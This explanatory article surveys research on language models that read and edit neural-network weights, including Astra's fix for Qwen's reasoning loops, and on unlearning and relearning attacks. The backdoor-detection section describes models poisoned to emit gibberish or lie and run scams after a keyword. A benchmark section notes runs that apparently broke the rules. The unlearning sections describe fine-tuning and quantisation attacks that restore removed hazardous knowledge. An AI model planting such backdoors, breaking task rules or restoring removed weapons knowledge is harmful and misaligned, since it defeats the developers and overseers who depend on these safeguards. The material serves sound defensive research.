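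Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and used them to compute u. It then edited the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19 (the model has 24 layers, numbered from 0). Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, took these results on practice problems from the published logs:

| Columns edited in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy |
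|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 per layer | 6 | 55% |

In the same logs, an edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%, so the choice of u matters. The gap between 48% and 55% could easily be chance, because the average batch had 64 problems (Kundu, 2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*).

Editing every column changes about 7.3 million weights. The final edit used only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u in looping text, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo, which found that 130,188 of these values had changed. The others were apparently the same after rounding.

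MATH-500 and GSM8K are mathematics tests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions. The last column gives the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit.

| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Flipping the component probably works better than removing it because other neurons and layers also add to the stream along u, and a negative component offsets some of that. On looping texts, the edit lowered the cosine similarity between the stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19 (Syed, 2026, *A Bias in Disguise*).

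In recordings of four loops, TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* also found that the edit changed the layer's output two to four times as much inside a loop as in the rest of the same run. The edit made the next token less predictable too. The share of loop tokens that the model gave a probability below 90% rose from 0.4% to 15.9%, which gives the model more chances to leave the loop.

### Choosing the columns with a linear program

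Astra found u in about 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and α. Barry noticed that a linear program could do this second step. A linear program minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints, and the edit's push at a token, v · h, is linear in v. Barry's version is:

minimise Σ|vⱼ|

v · h ≤ −δ for every looping token

|v · h| ≤ ε for every productive token

The first constraint requires a push of at least δ away from u inside loops, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. With real data no v satisfies every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so solving the program also selects the columns.

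In the two-neuron example, suppose h is (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, with δ = 12 and ε = 1. The constraints are 2v₁ + v₂ ≤ −12 and |v₂| ≤ 1. The solution v = (−6, 0) minimizes the objective, with a value of 6. Also editing the second neuron, as in (−5.5, −1), raises the value to 6.5. The program therefore edits only the first neuron, which is active at the looping token but not at the productive one. In this case, the edit is the same as with α = 6.

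Barry kept the eight most useful columns in each layer and solved the program again for only those columns. One version used Astra's u. The other used a direction from Qwen's own output and labeled the tokens with a simple repetition detector, so it didn't need a language model as editor.

| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
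| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic u | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The linear program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. Each solution took about a minute on a GPU, but comparing that with eight hours overstates the speedup, because Barry already knew which layers to edit and had tuned the program's settings on 128 other problems.

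*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real output. In Barry's tests, the advantage was only about four points on mathematics, and there was none on IFEval.

### When a weight edit equals a steering vector

A steering vector adds the same vector cu to the stream at every token, where c is a fixed number. A directional weight edit adds (v · h)u, which is equivalent only if v · h is the same at every token. In the two-neuron example, the edit adds −12u at the looping token, where h = (2, 1), and nothing at the productive token, where h = (0, 1). A steering vector of −12u would have the same effect at the looping token but would also change the productive one.

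In Astra's edit, v · h varies widely. Syed found that the amount the 64 neurons write along u varies from token to token by more than its own average. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent steering, in which the steering strength is a linear function of the current activations. Computing v · h at every token and adding (v · h)u would give exactly the same outputs without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues improved the edit by training v while keeping u fixed. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, also considers Astra's procedure the standard steering recipe that a competent researcher would have tried.

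Two interventions can have similar effects on behaviour without being mathematically equivalent. Barry reports that an ordinary steering vector has the same effect on behaviour as the edit.

Storing a constant steering vector in a model's weights is easy if the layer has a bias, but Qwen3.5's linear layers have none. Syed found a workaround by accident while fine-tuning only the weights with the largest gradients. The changes concentrated on four channels with nearly constant activations in the first three layers. One has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so changing its output column by Δ adds about −2.7Δ at every token, much as a bias would.

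To test this explanation, Syed trained only those four columns and then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors, one per layer. On 96 MATH-500 problems, the original model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7%, and the original model with the vectors 45.8%. The edited model finished its reasoning on 69 problems and the model with the vectors on 57, so the vectors reproduce the edit's effect closely but not exactly.

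To remove a direction u from the whole stream rather than from just two layers, one can replace the stream x with x − (u · x)u after every block at run time. To get the same result by editing weights, one must apply the edit with α = 1 to everything that adds to the stream, including the token embeddings, the attention output matrices and any biases. Editing only some of these leaves whatever the others add along u.

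### How much the gain depends on the settings

The edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Takehi and colleagues tried the same procedure on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that reached its token limit in only 8.5% of answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Qwen's thinking mode is on by default, and turning it off also stops the loops. The unedited model then scored 44% on MATH-500 in Toledo's test, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a range of 44% to 52% from an independent re-run with the same token limit. These scores are about as high as the edited model's. Astra's edit did not help in Syed's tests with thinking off, where the edited model scored 37.2% and the original scored 41.0%, a difference that could be chance.

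Other settings also affect the scores. Kundu found that, with thinking on, raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the unedited model's score from 7.8% to 19.6%, because fewer answers looped. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Pyke in which the gain from the edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Syed likewise found that, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and no penalty for repeated words, the edit raised the average score only from 15.4% to 18.9%. The edited model still writes long answers, with a median of about 23,000 tokens in Syed's run at the full limit, so a short limit cuts most of them off.

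Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the original report did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping loops. Syed's fine-tuning provides one such comparison. Training 1,398 selected weights brought the score at 4,096 tokens to about 43%, while training the same number of random weights brought it to only 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra edited, random weights worked as well as selected ones. The small share of weights in Astra's edit is therefore not strong evidence that Astra found a precise location for the fault.

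Also, u is not the only direction that works. The vectors that Syed's edit adds are nearly perpendicular to u. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search for a fix three more times, and it found three different edits, all in layer 23. These edits raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points, and the best one changed only 1,023 weights. Similarly, an earlier forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reports that many mutually perpendicular steering vectors each made a model write code. A direction that stops a behaviour can therefore be used to control it, but is not necessarily its only or main cause.

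Different fixes can also complement each other. At the full token limit, Syed's version of Astra's edit scored 52.1%, counting only finished answers. Adding Syed's 139,750-weight edit at half strength raised this to 62.2% and roughly halved the average answer length. Syed used the test problems themselves to choose among three strengths, so 62.2% may be slightly too high. The weaker of the two reduced strengths still scored 59.8%, above every reported score for the unedited model with thinking off. This suggests that thinking mode provides some extra ability, which the loops had been obscuring.

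## Language models that read and write weights directly

The edit that stopped Qwen's loops came from one of eight experiments in which Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to read, repair or write neural networks. In this approach, which they call weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model works out what a network's weights compute, or should compute, and changes them without gradient descent. Unlike a metanetwork, which has to train on thousands of other networks before it can edit one, Astra needs only a prompt. But its results depend heavily on what else the experimenters let it do.

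### Three kinds of access

In some experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in one reply, without tools. In others, it could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network. The least restrictive experiments also allowed a limited number of forward passes, each of which runs the network on a batch of inputs. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, argues that the original summary misleads readers by presenting all these experiments as a single technique. The table groups them as Honnibal does, with some figures from Maier. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard way to train a network by trial and error.

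| Access | Task | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | 4 of 4 right |
| Text only | Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | 3 of 3 right |
| Text only | Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | from 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Text only | Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,000 | 517 points, against 25 for PPO |
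| Python | Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | 6 of 6 right |
| Python | Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | failed in all 4 attempts |
| Python and forward passes | The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | 3 of 3 right |
| Python and forward passes | Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | won 81% to 84% of games against two small PPO networks |
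| Python and forward passes | Stop Qwen's loops | 800 million | MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Text-only access worked on networks of up to 172,000 weights, but every experiment on a language model used Python. Some of the samples are tiny. For example, random guessing has a one-in-eight chance of picking the flattering model three times out of three.

Forward passes made a large difference in Go. Against a PPO network of the same size, Astra's network won 26% to 43% of games when Astra had no forward passes and 70% to 79% when it had 50. In the Qwen experiment, a larger budget did not always help. With 25 passes, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and it followed instructions less well than a version Astra edited with 10 passes. Astra had one run per budget, so luck may explain some of these differences.

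### Writing a rule as weights

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball. A few weights are enough to express the simple rule of moving towards the ball's column. One hidden neuron computes relu(ball − paddle) and another computes relu(paddle − ball). The score for moving right is 100 times the first, the score for moving left is 100 times the second, and the score for staying is a fixed 50. If the ball is in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, the scores are 300, 0 and 50, so the paddle moves right. If both are in the same column, the paddle stays. With weights this large, the best move's score leads by so much that the network almost never picks another move.

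Astra's Breakout network works the same way but predicts further ahead. Goworek and colleagues, of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, found that two of its neurons track which way the ball is moving and four predict where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the network does not use information about the bricks.

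Their replication took three days and produced Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307 points. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515 points on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either.

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also translated the standard network back into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So the network is in effect a compiled program, and its weights are far easier to understand than those of a trained network.

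Earlier models could write a good program but not a good network. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs, so a program is still the better choice for playing the game well. The PPO baseline was also probably badly tuned, which makes the victory over it less impressive. Goworek and colleagues cite a PPO score of 679 on the same game, though the scoring may differ.

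Recognising handwritten digits is a harder test because no short program does it well. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for a classifier that picks the digit whose average image is closest, and 97% for a trained network of the same shape. That is a respectable result given that Astra, unlike the other two methods, had no access to the images, but it still shows how much the method depends on having a rule to write down.

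### What a model can read in raw weights

In the Turing Institute's tests, Astra and Opus 5.5 were each given the original four game networks three times. Both named the right game every time but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they do use the weights. However, the games are on a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt lists what each input represents, such as the player or a moving object. An input that is always zero gives its weights no gradient, so they stay close to their small initial values, and the first layer becomes a map of where things appeared during training. Goedecke drew such maps with three lines of Python, and the paddle's row is easy to see in the one for Breakout.

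Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games to test whether Astra reads more than the map. Astra was good at finding where things are but mostly missed what the actions do. In Whac-A-Mole, it correctly found the nine holes but incorrectly identified stepping on a mole as the way to hit it, when the player also has to choose the "do nothing" action while standing there. In a shooting game, Astra identified "up" and "down" as the actions that fire shots in only one run in three.

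Goedecke concludes that a competent researcher could have done everything in the original experiments. One reader objected that the maps are not obvious to people, and Goedecke replied that they are obvious to anyone who knows the toy games researchers use. He is still impressed that Astra did the arithmetic without a computer. Goworek and colleagues add that a model that reads weights can be useful without being better than a person, because studying networks involves a lot of repetitive inspection.

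Much smaller models can do some of this. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model named three of the games correctly, taking about an hour for each. In repeated tests by the Turing Institute, the same model was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled, which suggests that Willison's result was partly luck.

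The results are worse without labelled inputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One set of images was CIFAR-10, a famous dataset whose ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Opus recognised the dataset and, in one version of the test, named all ten classes correctly.

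Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network processes images. Opus noticed that these four outputs belong together but still named them by the standard order, so automobile and truck became deer and horse. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It had apparently used the weights to find the groups and its memory of CIFAR-10 to name them. Similarly, it described a very accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. It labelled the tree output "frog" because a feature that it read as dark green raised that output.

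Opus was better at arithmetic and worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. With the usual settings, a stored variance in such a network starts at 1 and can fall by at most 10% per step, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 point to three steps. Ahmed ran most tests only once and did not test Astra. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be too much for any reader. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

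### Looking for poisoned models

If a model could find hidden faults by reading weights, developers could check a downloaded network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million weights. They poisoned some of the models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

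Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison was present from the start of training. It picked correctly in 7 of 10 runs when the poison was added in a little extra training at the end, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The first task was easier because the two models came from separate training runs and differed in many ways. Astra's main evidence was that some rare tokens had trained weights only in the poisoned model. Astra took these tokens for the keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary.

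Another test used LoRA adapters that gave a small Qwen model different personalities. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair, which made the model either lie or run scams, in 23 of 32 cases. That is unlikely to be chance, although the cases reused just four adapters. When the malicious behaviour appeared only after a keyword, Astra did no better than guessing, scoring 13 and 17 out of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort.

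Astra did not find the keyword or describe what the poisoned model does in any of the tests. Metanetworks that detect backdoors are more accurate, but they need many examples of the attack. Because Astra needs no examples, it might be worth testing a model further if Astra flags it, but Astra not flagging a model would be very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### One editing session

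*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) tests how well language models edit image classifiers. One kind of request is to move a bird species from the class "landbird" to "waterbird" and leave everything else unchanged.

The editor is given five support images of the species, with the new label, and 64 reference images, for which the network's predictions should stay the same. It observes only the network's responses to these images, not the images themselves. It can test the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make 8 edits, but it cannot compute gradients.

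In a typical session, the editor works mainly on the classifier's last layer, which computes a score for each class from a list of features. The editor looks for features that are strong in the support images and weak in the reference images. It raises the weights from these features to the new class and lowers their weights to the old class. Then it tests the result, undoes or rescales the edit if necessary, and submits. The median session took about three minutes with Astra or Opus 5.5.

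Suppose two features average (2, 1) in the support images and (0, 1) in the reference images. The old class has weights (1, 1) and the new class (0, 1), so an average support image scores 3 for the old class and 1 for the new one. The editor moves 0.75 of the first weight from the old class to the new, so the old class now has weights (0.25, 1) and the new class (0.75, 1). The average support image now scores 1.5 and 2.5, and its prediction changes as requested. The scores of an image with features (0, 1) don't change. But an image of another species with features (1, 1), which scored 2 and 1 before the edit, now scores 1.25 and 1.75, so its prediction changes too.

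### Training a network to be easy to edit

That side effect occurs because the other species shares the edited feature. Ropinski and Kranz therefore train the classifier in advance to keep different concepts in different features. Their method, Edit-Ready Training (ERT), simulates an edit at each training step:

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here W is the last layer's weight matrix, and d marks the eight features that differ most between the support and reference images. The vectors e_t and e_y select the rows of the new and old classes. The edit is a rank-one update that adds βd to one row and subtracts it from the other. Its size is

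β = (m + 1) / (2μ · d)

where μ is the average feature vector of the support images and m is the old class's average lead on them. This makes the new class lead by 1 on average. In the example, m = 2 and μ · d = 2, which gives the 0.75 above. In a second version, d is the whole difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, and the simulated edit first deletes what every row has along it.

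The training loss is

L = L₀ + λ₁ · CE(edited network, new class) + λ₂ · KL(p ‖ p′)

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss. CE is the same kind of loss for the edited network, on images of the concept that were not used to make the edit. KL measures how far the edit shifts the predicted probabilities on the reference images, from p to p′. Gradient descent reduces the total by changing the original weights throughout the network, and the program then discards the simulated edit.

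The idea comes from *Editable Neural Networks*, where training of this kind more than halved the damage from gradient edits. That method simulates an edit as one or more gradient steps, W′ = W − η∇L_S(W), where L_S is the loss on the support images and η is the step size. ERT replaces these steps with the kind of edit that language models make.

Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit on held-out images for success and side effects. These are the average net scores in two of the settings where ordinary networks were hard to edit:

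| Setting | Editor | Ordinary training | ERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30, fixing a confusion between two classes | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Entity-30, fixing a confusion between two classes | Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds with a vision transformer | GPT-6 Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds with a vision transformer | Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit, and special training added little. No method was best in every setting, but ERT had the best average for both editors. It has a built-in advantage, since Ropinski and Kranz modelled its simulated edits on the ones Opus made in an earlier trial. ERT also has to happen before an edit is needed, so it can't help with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

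### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, compare language models on 42 tasks, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Their score for an edit is

gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, damage is the loss on other tests, and the last two quantities are the shares of two budgets that the edit uses. An edit with a gain of 0.8 and damage of 0.1 that uses half of each budget scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.58.

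| Track | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing networks from zero | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.369 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing without data | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

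The third track mixes impossible requests with ones that are hard but possible, and a good editor should refuse only the impossible ones. A request counts as impossible if it asks for complex knowledge that the model never had and sets tight limits on the edit. Both conditions are needed because ROME can insert a single new fact. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other two models scored lower. Such editors may damage a network while trying to bring out an ability it doesn't have, or leave a fault unrepaired when they could fix it.

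The low scores for repair and compression are partly due to the tasks. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution relied on help that the editors did not get, such as gradients. Runs that seemed to break the rules also count as zero until someone reviews them. These made up 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42. GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score is not fully comparable.

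### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights. The model could run code 200 times and make 20 forward passes, but it could not compute gradients. One of its tools reduced a matrix's output along a chosen direction, the same operation that stopped the smaller Qwen model's loops. Before the model submitted an edit, the program tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use.

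The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the other three produced significant gains on 490 new mathematics problems, from 57.2% to 61.3% in one and to 63.8% in the other. Every session started from the original weights, so the larger gain of 6.6 points comes from one edit rather than an accumulation of edits, although Fan and colleagues present the result as a model that keeps getting better. The edited model also ran out of tokens less often. On one problem the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times, so at least part of the gain again comes from stopping loops.

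In a second task, the model repaired a damaged copy of itself. The team had replaced eight rows of one MLP matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as normal, which cut the copy's score to zero. The model found the matrix and wrote new values without access to the originals. The new values brought the score on mathematics problems back to 33% and restored 83% of the original accuracy on six image tests, which the model had not used for the repair. Rows that large are easy to find with a little code, so choosing the new values was probably the harder part.

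Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew its edits, and the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its own score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they base this on very few sessions per size, and even the 27B model withdrew its edit in its first session.

### Newer models with code and feedback

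Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did much better on handwritten digits than Astra did in the Turing Institute's test. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Fable wrote code that sets all 5,994 weights of a small image network. It could make up to 50 attempts, and after each one it received the network's errors on 10,000 training images. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on new images, about the same as 50 steps of gradient descent. The networks use hand-designed detectors for strokes, loops and corners, much like the digit readers of the 1990s.

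Fable also had code, feedback and a network type better suited to images, so the gain over Astra's 50% does not come only from a stronger model. In the best run, the first attempt scored 71% before any feedback.

Oksanen tested Astra and Fable on a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor. The network had learned to steer a different machine, which responded faster than the new tractor. Without simulations, Fable's repairs succeeded only occasionally. With 25 simulated drives, both models repaired the network, and both also wrote a working one from scratch, which a conventional search method failed to do. Gradient descent gave more accurate steering but needed far more simulation. The language models' networks then steered a real tractor without anyone stepping in. Oksanen ran only one session per model for each starting network, so the success rate is uncertain.

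A language model can also produce part of a new model and leave the rest to training. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that turns statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables. These tables make up 97% of the new model's stored data. Gradient descent trains the rest, a network of 103 million weights. The new model had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for an ordinary model with the same number of trained weights.

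## Removing knowledge and testing whether it is gone

Language models sometimes learn things their developers don't want them to, such as private details, copyrighted text or facts useful for building weapons. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of machine unlearning as removing the influence of such material while preserving the model's other capabilities. Subtracting a task vector or overwriting a fact can serve the same purpose, but most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on examples of what it should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set).

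### Three aims

Unlearning can have three aims. A developer may only want the model to stop stating something, and training it to refuse can achieve that. A stricter aim is to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the material. The strictest is to ensure that nobody can easily restore the knowledge, which matters most for models with public weights because anyone can fine-tune them. Any model can learn a fact from enough text about it, so the natural baseline is the effort needed to teach the fact to a model that never knew it.

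Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can meet the second aim and fail the third. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two almost completely agreed, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model's weights therefore still held some information about Korean that could not be seen in its outputs.

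*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) discusses a further requirement, "deep unlearning", under which the model must also be unable to infer the removed fact from what it retains. For example, a model that no longer outputs that Ann is Bob's mother fails this requirement if it can still infer this from the retained fact that Bob is Ann's son.

### The main objectives

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a text. It has no upper limit, and its gradient grows as p falls. For a single answer with probability p, the gradient with respect to the answer's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Training that continues too long damages everything that shares weights with the answer, as it did in the toxicity tests on GPT-2.

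Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

With α = 0, this is plain gradient ascent. The extra term directly protects only what the retain set covers, and the first term is still unbounded.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, puts a limit on the push. Its loss for a text in the forget set is

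L = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a positive number. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. The factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes unlikely. For an answer that starts at 90%, with β = 1, the two methods push on its raw score as follows:

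| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well. It can still fail, and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) leaves NPO out of one set of results because the model collapsed. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, NPO also ends in a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. One remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains against the worst small change δ:

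minimise over θ the maximum over small δ of L(θ + δ)

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, models trained this way still regained much of the unwanted ability under longer fine-tuning.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activations. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ those of the original model, u a fixed random direction and c a fixed size. The loss is

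L = ‖h − cu‖² on forget texts + α‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts

RMU's first term pushes the activations for unwanted topics towards a meaningless vector, so later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps the activations for other texts where they were. RMU can still damage related knowledge that the model should keep. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied it to hazardous biology and computer security in Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the targeted texts, but also about 100-fold on texts from the same fields whose content the model should have kept. It did not change on general text, so a test that compares only hazardous and general text would miss the damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds expert-level but safe questions close to the forbidden topic.

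By contrast, three of the 12 methods in the same evaluation had almost no effect on this model. RMU's other weakness is that fine-tuning can undo the misdirection if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method removes the answer completely if

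I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that cannot be guessed from one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They apply unlearning to the model for both groups, fine-tune it on T alone, and test it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any facts in V that return must still have been in the weights.

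They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three collections covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main measure was

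recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that retained accuracy fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

The measure somewhat exaggerates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so if the original model scores 70%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%.

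The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallower and easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

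They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test would probably miss facts hidden separately, each in its own part of the network, so a low score does not prove the facts are gone. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

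### Tests on newer methods and models

Later evaluations have mostly found the same weakness. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned models for 200 steps after unlearning with RMU, ELM or the paper's own method, K-FADE, and none of the three methods withstood the fine-tuning. K-FADE still has a practical advantage for a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune through its servers, because the company can add the stored unlearning update again afterwards.

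*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested reasoning models and found that one hardened model showed the unwanted behaviour in only 2% to 3% of new cases after fine-tuning on ten of the original examples. After fine-tuning on 25, it showed the behaviour in 88.3% of new cases, an increase that a test stopping at ten examples would have missed.

Fine-tuning a model on the material it was meant to forget can't show whether the model still held that knowledge or learned it again. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained quality, but deteriorated after one pass of fine-tuning on its forget set. The deterioration shows that a high initial score guarantees little, but it doesn't show that the facts were still in the model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, has a better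 design. It tests on facts that the attacker did not train on, and compares the result with a model that was trained only on the retained data and then given the same amount of fine-tuning.

Some attacks teach the model nothing about the forgotten facts, so recovering those facts is stronger evidence that the model still held them. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which rounding the weights to fewer bits restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered facts by asking the model questions, often more easily with questions that take several steps of reasoning than with direct ones.

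The format of the retraining text also affects whether forgotten facts return. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on texts about the same people in a new format did not restore the forgotten facts, but fine-tuning on texts about other people in the original format did. The questions in Deeb and Roger's two groups also share a format, which may explain much of why retraining on one group restores the other. But training on a format can't teach a model someone's birthday, so the facts must still have been in the model.

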